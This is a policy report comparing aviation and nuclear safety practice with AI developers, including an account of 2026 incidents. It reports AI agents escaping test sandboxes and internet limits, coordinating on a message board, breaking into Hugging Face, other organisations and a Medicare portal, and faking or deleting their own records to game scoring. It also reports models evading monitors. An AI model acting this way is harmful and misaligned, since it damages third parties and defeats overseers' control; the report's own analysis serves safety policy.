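The FAA and the NRC can check a design against standards that took decades to develop. Some standards were written in response to accidents, such as Britain's rule on fatigue testing, which followed the Comet crashes. These standards work best for familiar designs. The NRC's older reactor rules assumed that ordinary water would cool the fuel, so companies with other designs had to ask for exemptions. In March 2026 the agency published Part 53, a set of rules that it says can be used for any type of reactor. If a different coolant can cause this much difficulty in a mature field, standards for frontier models will be much harder to write. *Certified Safe* lists the lack of specific requirements, and of reliable tests for them, among the main obstacles to its proposal.

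Aviation and nuclear regulators also know many of the ways aircraft and reactors fail. The FAA's reporting rule lists 13 kinds of event, including engine failures, brake failures and the loss of more than one electrical generator. An engineer can recognise each of them and roughly judge how dangerous it is. A similar list for AI might include stolen model weights or a model that disables its own monitoring, but nobody knows how much it would leave out. Relying on such lists is risky even in a mature industry. Pilots already had a procedure for runaway stabilisers, a familiar fault, but MCAS on the MAX caused one in a form that two crews could not overcome.

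An approved aircraft design stays mostly the same. It is defined by its drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing methods, and a major change needs a new or amended approval, according to the FAA's *Original Design Approval Process*. AI developers keep changing their models after release, and requiring a full examination each time would slow down fixes, including safety fixes. A regulator would have to separate small changes from large ones, and developers would have the same incentive Boeing had with MCAS to describe a large change as small. An AI regulator could borrow the NRC's test for changes to a reactor, but without a good theory of how models work, the developer would often have to examine the model again to find out whether a change passed.

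## What high-reliability organisations do, and whether AI developers can do it

Regulators see only a small part of what happens at a nuclear plant or an airline. Safety in the rest depends on safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that shape how an organisation treats hazards when nobody is checking. Some organisations seem unusually good at this and have far fewer serious accidents than expected for such hazardous work. Researchers call them high-reliability organisations. If AI developers could learn to work this way, an approval body could put more trust in what they do between examinations.

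### Chernobyl and the idea of safety culture

Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reviewed the Chernobyl accident twice. In August 1986, four months after it happened, Soviet experts told them that the operators had broken a series of rules, and the advisers found this plausible. They later learned of serious faults in the reactor's design, and in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992) they shifted much of the blame from the operators to the designers and regulators.

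The accident happened during a test of whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The reactor was supposed to produce 700 megawatts of heat, but its power had fallen much lower and the operators could only bring it back to 200. They changed the test on the spot without stopping to think. They had also pulled out almost all the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction.

The reactor was unstable in this condition because extra steam in the core raised the power, which made more steam. Inserting the rods to shut it down probably made things worse. Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that slowed the reaction, and as the rods went in, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly sped the reaction up. Engineers had discovered this flaw at another plant in 1983, but nobody corrected it. Chernobyl's staff had never learned the causes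 of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad.

The advisers still thought the operators had acted very badly, but found that some of the supposed violations had broken no rule. For example, the chief engineer had approved switching off the emergency cooling system. Switching it off probably didn't affect the accident, but the operators left it off for much longer than necessary, and the advisers saw this as a sign of how lightly the staff took safety equipment.

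The IAEA's advisers introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986. *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defines it as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that make safety an overriding priority and give safety issues "the attention warranted by their significance". Without it, staff at a plant with good equipment and detailed rules may still switch the equipment off, or keep following a procedure mechanically after the situation has changed. In the foreword to *INSAG-15* (IAEA, 2002), the agency's head wrote that winning the workforce's commitment to safety was as important as engineered safeguards and formal management systems.

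The advisers expected every manager to claim that their safety culture was already good, so they added more than 100 questions to help people look for evidence. These included what a worker would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked wrong, and whether the company had ever refused someone a promotion because of their attitude to safety. The questions are sensible, but they came from experienced people's judgement, not from data showing that plants with better answers have fewer accidents. Poor safety culture can also be blamed for any accident, because an investigator can always find bad habits afterwards and call them the cause.

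### What the Berkeley researchers saw

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to avoid disasters. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control system and the electricity company PG&E, including its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value because the researchers didn't yet know enough to ask the right questions. They relied on long, close observation instead.

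Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, describe two aircraft carriers that they followed from California to the South China Sea. The researchers, who had expected a strict hierarchy, found that even the most junior sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior first. Officers did not punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right.

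The crew also checked each other constantly. A jet landing on a carrier catches one of four cables stretched across the deck. Each cable runs to its own machine, and the crew must set all four for the aircraft's weight because the jet may catch any of them. Too heavy a setting can tear off the jet's hook, and too light a setting can let the jet roll into the sea. Separate teams set each machine, and as many as a dozen people listened for mistakes. In 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, the *Enterprise* had no recorded setting error that caused the loss of an aircraft. By the 3/n rule, that puts the rate of such errors below about three per million settings.

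Almost the whole crew of a carrier changed every 40 months, and many sailors were only about 20. The researchers thought that the constant retraining this required kept people alert. The retraining took time, though, and when the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment visibly increased. The crew of the *Enterprise* was skilled at landing aircraft, but the ship still ran aground off San Diego, and the researchers suspected that an unusually demanding exercise was partly responsible.

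Air traffic controllers, by contrast, seldom changed jobs, and they kept a wide margin of safety by leaving five miles between aircraft. In Roberts's account, these organisations were all reluctant to learn their main task by trial and error, because they feared they would not get another trial after the first error. The worry about a first critical try with AI is very similar.

### Five principles in practice

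Karl Weick joined the Berkeley project early on, and he and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised in five principles how such organisations work. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* illustrates the principles, mostly with aviation examples.

*Preoccupation with failure* means treating small faults as warnings of bigger ones. In 2016, Saab reported that some of its airliners had circuit breakers with the wrong rating. Mechanics could have just replaced them, but Saab's engineers worked out that the mistake could cause wires to overheat and start a fire, so the company published a warning.

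*Reluctance to simplify* means not settling for the first convenient explanation. If a circuit breaker keeps tripping, a careful crew looks for an electrical fault instead of assuming the breaker is unreliable. After foam struck the space shuttle Columbia during its launch in 2003, NASA managers settled for a convenient explanation and treated the damage as a maintenance problem. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board.

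*Sensitivity to operations* means knowing what is really happening on the front line. One hospital administrator called managers to a meeting scheduled for several hours, ended it early and told them to spend the remaining time talking to staff on the wards.

*Commitment to resilience* means preparing to cope when something fails. On the carriers, most officers and many experienced sailors knew several jobs besides their own, so they could take over in an emergency.

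*Deference to expertise* means letting the person who knows most about a problem decide, whatever their rank. The junior sailor's power to halt flights is one example. Airlines had to teach this after accidents in which a junior crew member had noticed the danger. On Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began take-off while another jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear but didn't press the point, and 583 people died. Airlines now train co-pilots to challenge captains, and captains to listen. A junior crew member can say "Captain, you must listen!" before a warning of extreme danger.

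### How nuclear companies police each other

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends a couple of weeks at a plant watching people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 to 5 and reports the result to the company's chief executive. The public doesn't see the ratings, but chief executives know how their plants compare with others, so a bad rating can embarrass them in front of their peers.

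A bad rating can also raise what a company pays for insurance. The companies jointly own Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. By law, the companies also share the cost of harm to the public. If the damage from an accident exceeds the roughly $500 million of insurance a plant carries, the owners of all American power reactors may have to pay up to about $160 million per reactor.

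An example with invented numbers shows why companies in this position would police each other. Suppose each of ten companies has a 1% chance of an accident every year. An accident would cost the company responsible $2 billion and each of the others $1 billion, partly through lost public support. A company's expected loss from its own accidents is $20 million a year, but its expected loss from the other nine companies' accidents is:

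9 × 1% × $1 billion = $90 million a year

It would gain more from halving the other companies' risk than from eliminating its own.

Peer pressure works better when a regulator backs it. According to Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its executives were not dealing with the problem, and the company's two top executives soon left.

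American reactors had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980, and typically fewer than one a year by 2000. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the NRC also tightened its rules during this period. Both organisations missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaking acid ate almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid before workers found the hole in 2002.

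AI developers have some of the same incentive, because a disaster caused by one could bring strict rules for all. But American electricity companies mostly served separate regions, so they could let each other's engineers into their plants without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, and a visitor from a rival could learn valuable secrets, so their inspectors would probably have to come from elsewhere.

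Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something like this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), with outside evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. To have INPO's influence, the evaluators would also need a way to penalise companies for bad findings, perhaps through insurance or a regulator with the power to act.

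### The case that some accidents are unavoidable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, even when the people running them have good habits. Complexity means that parts can affect each other in unexpected ways, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

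In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's, using the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident, but Sagan found many near misses, some of which resulted from safety measures. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if communications failed, the crew could check whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed near the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. A nuclear explosion there could have looked like the Soviet attack the crew was supposed to watch for.

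Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how people can gradually come to accept a danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing seven people, because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. When seals were damaged on earlier flights, engineers and managers studied the damage, noted that the shuttle had survived, and came to accept a little more each time. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". She found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, so stricter obedience would not have saved the shuttle. An AI developer could come to accept danger in the same way if each new model failed to follow instructions slightly more often in tests and nothing terrible happened.

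Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), criticise both theories. They object that Perrow classifies whole industries as complex or tightly coupled, when engineers can often choose how closely to connect the parts of a system. For example, air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and leave space between aircraft, so there is time to correct a mistake. Perrow's classification also fits the accident record badly. It ranks aircraft among the riskiest systems and mining fairly low, but flying is very safe and mining has long been dangerous. AI developers could also loosen the coupling in their systems, for instance by making an AI agent wait for a person's approval before it changes anything important.

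Leveson and colleagues mainly criticise the Berkeley research for confusing reliability with safety. In 1999, every part of NASA's Mars Polar Lander worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal. The software treated this signal as a landing and switched off the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. Similarly, an AI agent that reliably finishes its tasks isn't necessarily safe, and it could do more damage than an unreliable one.

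They also explain why the junior sailor's power works so well. The sailor can only stop a landing, which is almost always safer because there is little other traffic around the ship. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft.

### Evidence that the practices work

The Berkeley researchers picked organisations with excellent records and described their practices. This can't show that the practices caused the records, because less safe organisations might do the same things. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still has this weakness. She also lists among recent failures of reliability the 2010 gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, which killed eight people. The pipeline belonged to PG&E, the owner of Diablo Canyon, so good practice in one part of a company evidently does not guarantee it in another.

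The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia. Over those years it also introduced safer flight decks and better landing systems, so only part of the improvement can be due to culture, and it is hard to tell how much.

Hospitals offer a better test, because many adopted practices from aviation at a known date. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (2009), Haynes and colleagues introduced a checklist for surgical teams in eight hospitals, and deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%. The Canadian province of Ontario later pushed nearly all its hospitals to use checklists. Urbach and colleagues studied 101 of them in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) and found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The Ontario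 teams may have ticked the boxes mechanically, as the IAEA's advisers would have feared, or the earlier study may have overstated the benefit.

Some hospitals have tried to change much more than one practice. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, an informal online essay, describes a hospital programme in which serious safety events reportedly fell to zero over nine years. The essay calls this hard to believe, and the result deserves caution because the hospital's own staff decided which events counted.

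Leveson and colleagues found only one organisation that had clearly succeeded in putting safety before everything else, the US Navy programme that keeps submarines watertight. It had not lost a submarine to a failed hull in 45 years. But the programme covers a narrow danger that always ruins the mission, and the Navy doesn't have to worry about a competitor reaching the market first. The evidence is good enough to justify copying cheap, specific practices, but too weak for an approval body to accept a good safety culture in place of technical safeguards.

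### What AI developers have done so far

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of senior staff advised on dangerous models, the chief executive or someone he chose made the decision, and the board could reverse it. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and a designated safety officer. Both policies put the decision near the top of the company, well above the engineers who might notice a problem first.

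Either company could give those engineers something like the sailor's power. Halting a training run is like stopping a landing because the developer can save the model and resume later, losing only time and money. Suddenly withdrawing a model that hospitals depend on could do harm, so a developer would need to prepare a replacement before letting junior staff switch it off.

Developers paused some of their work several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several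 weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around an internet restriction during training, and OpenAI then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

These pauses were costly, and they show that a large developer can stop when it wants to. But the companies stopped after their models had reached outside computers, while the sailor on the flight deck stops a landing before the crash. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, is more encouraging because warning signs in internal tests were enough to stop a public release. The model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).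 But outsiders don't know how many other warnings the company has overruled.

Anthropic has meanwhile weakened its promise to stop. Its first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A reasonable argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one overtakes it, the world may be no safer. But the new policy frees Anthropic from having to pause when the race is closest and the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Its pauses in August show that it will sometimes stop anyway, but they lasted weeks and are weak evidence that it would accept a delay of a year.

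AI developers have scored poorly in outside ratings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on AI, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored better than D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The institute relied on public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so its grades reflect policies more than what employees do. INPO's inspectors can watch staff at work in the control room.

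Employees know more about daily practice, but mostly speak publicly after they leave. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, said when he resigned in 2024 that safety culture had taken "a backseat to shiny products". In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. People who resign in protest are not typical employees, so an approval body could get a fairer picture of a company from a confidential survey of all staff, like the one that revealed fear of retribution at the FAA.

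### What stands in the way

Research rewards people for doing something new, while reliable operations depend on doing the same thing well thousands of times. Leveson and colleagues point out that the Berkeley organisations had nearly complete technical knowledge of stable processes, whereas AI developers have neither the knowledge nor the stability. The Navy did absorb new technology, but it lost many of those 776 aircraft while crews were learning to handle jets and redesigned decks. Rochlin and colleagues note that the crews learned it all on the job. An AI developer cannot safely learn that way if a single failure might be irrecoverable.

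Even so, much of the work at an AI company is repetitive. Staff control access to model weights, check what permissions an agent has and watch for alarms. They could rehearse a shutdown every month. The example of the Navy's submarine programme suggests that companies could start with one danger, such as a model in training reaching outside computers without permission, and make preventing it an absolute priority. Deference to expertise is harder to copy, as *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* points out, because the people best at designing models may not be the best at recognising danger.

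Competition makes each of these practices harder to adopt, since a company that pauses may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. The disadvantage may be smaller than managers think. When Leveson and colleagues simulated a NASA space programme, attempts to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2%, because engineers had to redo more work. Emphasising safety early saved time and money. This was a simulation of spacecraft development, though, and the result may not apply to AI companies, which can sell a model long before they have found all its faults.

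Culture also takes years to change. In 1987 Rochlin and colleagues guessed that the Soviet navy, which was building its first large carrier, would need several two- or three-year training cycles to approach Western performance, and would probably lose some lives. AI developers release new generations of models much faster than that, while hiring people who have never worked anywhere with a strong safety culture.

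A regulator can't order a developer to have the right habits, but it can make them easier to keep. The pressure on safety staff is likely to be greatest after a pause, when everyone else wants to get back to work. OpenAI has said it will resume training when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to the company. The NRC kept Peach Bottom shut for two years, until the owner had shown that its management had changed. An AI regulator with the same power could decide when a developer may restart after a serious incident, so safety staff would not have to win the argument alone.

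## How near misses are reported and investigated

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but didn't, often because somebody noticed the problem in time or conditions happened to be mild. Near misses are most valuable where accidents are too rare to learn from or too serious to wait for, because they reveal the same weaknesses with much less harm.

Suppose an airport's landing instructions are ambiguous, and one in ten of the crews who misread them hits a hill. The other nine get away with it. If a share r of these survivors report their mistake, and one report is enough to get the instructions corrected, then:

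chance of a correction before the first crash = 0.9r / (0.9r + 0.1)

For the same airport and crews, the chance is 82% if half of the survivors report and 47% if only one in ten does.

After someone reports a near miss, correcting the problem still takes time. Someone else has to work out why it happened, warn everyone exposed to the same danger and make sure they change something. The process can fail at any step, including the report itself. The captain of a Lion Air 737 MAX that nearly crashed in October 2018 did not mention in his report the action that had saved the aircraft, and the next day's crew didn't know to take it.

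### Two warnings that never arrived

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in bad weather. The controller cleared it for the approach while it was still more than 40 miles away. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, and the controller assumed the pilots would stay clear of the hills on their own. The aircraft hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

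Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had interpreted the same kind of clearance the same way and narrowly missed the same ridge. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots. The warning did not reach TWA's pilots because the airlines had no regular way to share such information.

A warning from the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was held up at a later stage. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The gauge the operators relied on showed the water level rising, so they cut back the emergency water supply. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the fuel was unharmed.

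Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, understood that the incident could have been much worse. In February 1978 one of them, Bert Dunn, wrote that the same mistake at higher power could uncover the core, and asked the company to give operators new instructions. Another department worried that the new instructions might cause a different problem, and the company did not resolve the question for months. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another electricity company, had separately worked out that the gauge could mislead operators. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, but neither warned the plants.

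On 28 March 1979 the operators of Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, faced the same fault and made the same mistake, but with the reactor at nearly full power. They took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted. The manufacturer and the regulator already had the report and a correct analysis of it, but nobody had the job of turning the analysis into a warning, so more reporting would not have prevented the accident. Afterwards the NRC created an office to study operating experience and chose Michelson to run it.

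### Reporting to someone who can't punish you

The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all submit reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts may phone the reporter for details, then remove anything that would identify the person and return the slip with their name. They alert the FAA or whoever else can fix an urgent hazard, and put a selection of the reports in a public database.

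People who file reports also get limited immunity. A pilot who broke a rule can avoid a fine or suspension by showing that they filed a report within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have a clean record for the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. The reports are much better for discovering hazards than for measuring how common those hazards are, because people choose what to report and a pilot who has just broken a rule has an extra reason to file one.

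The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* proposed a similar confidential database for people who work in AI. Confidentiality would be harder to protect in AI because only a handful of companies could be the source of a report about a frontier model escaping from a test, whereas tens of thousands of pilots could have written an anonymous report about a misread altitude. Public databases can't replace confidential reporting because they depend on somebody having already disclosed the event. For example, the OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is an AI-generated summary based on a news article.

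Some organisations publish near misses without being asked. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both events near misses and spent more on security as a result.

### Investigators who don't assign blame

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents. In 1975 Congress separated it completely from the transport department, which includes the aviation regulator, the FAA, so the board can criticise the regulator as freely as it criticises airlines. It can demand documents and testimony. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers who know the aircraft, but the board runs the investigation and writes the conclusions.

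The NTSB investigates to find causes, not to decide who should pay, and by law its reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages. It can't order changes, but it makes recommendations that the government has to answer publicly. After TWA Flight 514 crashed, the NTSB criticised both the crew's decision to descend and the procedures for clearing aircraft to land, and the FAA changed the procedures.

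AI has no investigative body like the NTSB. When AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, the developers themselves decided which outsiders could examine the incidents and what to show them.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. It had reduced the models' safeguards and meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Agents that were stuck, often on tasks that turned out to be impossible, got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used an improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been looking for clues about how the test would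 be scored.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It made the attack public on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked it to the attack the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

That was fairly quick, but OpenAI had missed earlier chances. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team saw one agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed a shared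 server. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing because the managers handling the problem didn't realise what the agents had been using it for. As at Babcock & Wilcox, some people in the company had crucial information that the people making the decision lacked.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days on its premises, questioned nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. This was unusually good access for outsiders, but OpenAI chose the dates and questions and could remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report notes. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response, so the public account of the missed warnings comes mainly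 from OpenAI.

There was also far too much material for three people to read. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting decisions partly out of worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this worry, because they would not need an invitation.

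Besides pausing some of its work, OpenAI changed its rules for responding to alerts. After the most serious ones, staff must now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning to tests like these. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

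OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had found three cases by the next day. Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected, and they broke into three real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

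The first search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, since the models had said they believed the targets were simulated. By September, after the fuller investigation, it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic now sets security requirements for the outside companies that run such tests. This matters because one supplier had built the tests in all four cases, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out.

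METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It runs for at least eight weeks, includes records from outside the dates of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. METR would like more access because, according to The Decoder, it says a thorough investigation requires the ability to run the models involved and search their training data for similar behaviour.

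The slowest disclosure concerned a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around the portal's blocks and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The company had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that staff opened the email a day and a half later, took the portal offline on 15 September and informed the prime minister's office on 19 September.

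| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the victim learned who was responsible | When the developer's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | By 21 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's first three | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

OpenAI said it delayed reporting the Medicare breach because it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it should have given notice sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported.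 The government set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation with its signals intelligence agency. Officials could compare their own server logs with OpenAI's account, but the company held the record of what the agent had been doing and why. Australia is now considering a mandatory reporting scheme.

OpenAI did not disclose another case, in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki about programming. Outside researchers revealed the edits to the public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reported that the company had thought the behaviour too similar to cases it had already shared. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI had also classed such misbehaviour as a research matter rather than a security one, so the wiki case didn't go through the process that led to disclosure in July. But repeated incidents are important evidence. Relief valves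 had stuck open several times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island, and each new case was a reason for more concern.

AI investigators have a great advantage over crash investigators because they can rerun part of an incident. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. When researchers restarted it from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real software project during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the attack in 83% of reruns from one point, compared with at most 13% for three other models. Investigators can therefore use one near miss to estimate how often the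 same situation would end badly, whereas in aviation they could get that estimate only by waiting for more flights.

### What developers must report by law

Fortune (2026) wrote that no American law required OpenAI to disclose incidents like the wiki case. A California law, SB 53, has required developers to report some incidents since January 2026, but it defines incidents narrowly. The European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty.

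| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
| What they report | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
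| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |

Fortune gives the European reporting deadline as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. Those figures come from a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law. The code also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but wouldn't say when.

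Most near misses fall outside both laws. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it could qualify under California's law only as a case of deception. That category excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke and requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the intrusion qualifies. American nuclear plants, by comparison, must phone the NRC within hours about certain events that hurt no one, such as an emergency cooling system starting when it was needed, and send a written report within 60 days.

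These duties also don't require the developer to tell the organisation whose computers its model entered, although other laws may. For Medicare, such a warning was the most urgent need, because the portal stayed open to the same attack for almost three months. A better rule would require a short warning to the victim within a day or two and a fuller report to the government later.

New York and Illinois have also passed reporting requirements (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents California's law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and says the state still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Adding near misses to the definition of a reportable incident would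 be an obvious way to do that.

### Whether to offer immunity

Developers have good reason to fear that candour will be used against them. In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over Hugging Face, and other states asked it to preserve documents. A lawyer who saw this might well advise the next developer to investigate less and write less down. Anthropic found its incidents only because it chose to look for them.

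Wide immunity would remove the financial pressure to prevent harm. It would be especially hard to justify for a company that ignored several warnings. NASA's scheme avoids much of this problem because it protects only individuals from a penalty, and only for honest mistakes that they report promptly. It doesn't protect an airline from paying the victims of a crash. OpenAI would not have qualified under similar terms in the Medicare case, since it waited at least 29 days after documenting the breach to report it.

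An AI scheme could copy those limits. An engineer who promptly reported an unintended mistake would be safe from dismissal and fines, and courts could not use the report itself as evidence. Victims could still sue, using facts from other sources. The regulator could also reduce a company's fine for prompt reporting and increase it for delay, so that companies would never save money by keeping quiet. Some reluctance to report would remain, but that seems better than excusing negligence in return for information.

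### Failures that nobody sees

Reporting and investigating a near miss depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. A pilot who has just missed a hill usually knows it, but AI agents, unlike faulty valves, can deliberately hide a failure. The agents in the Hugging Face incident worked extensively on faking or deleting their own records because they thought the records would be used to score them. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in about 7% of the records they examined. These entries were small, obvious experiments. The investigators saw no sign of successful tampering on a larger scale, but could not rule it out.

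A model may also mislead its monitors without altering any records. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on its own incidents, the software missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated.

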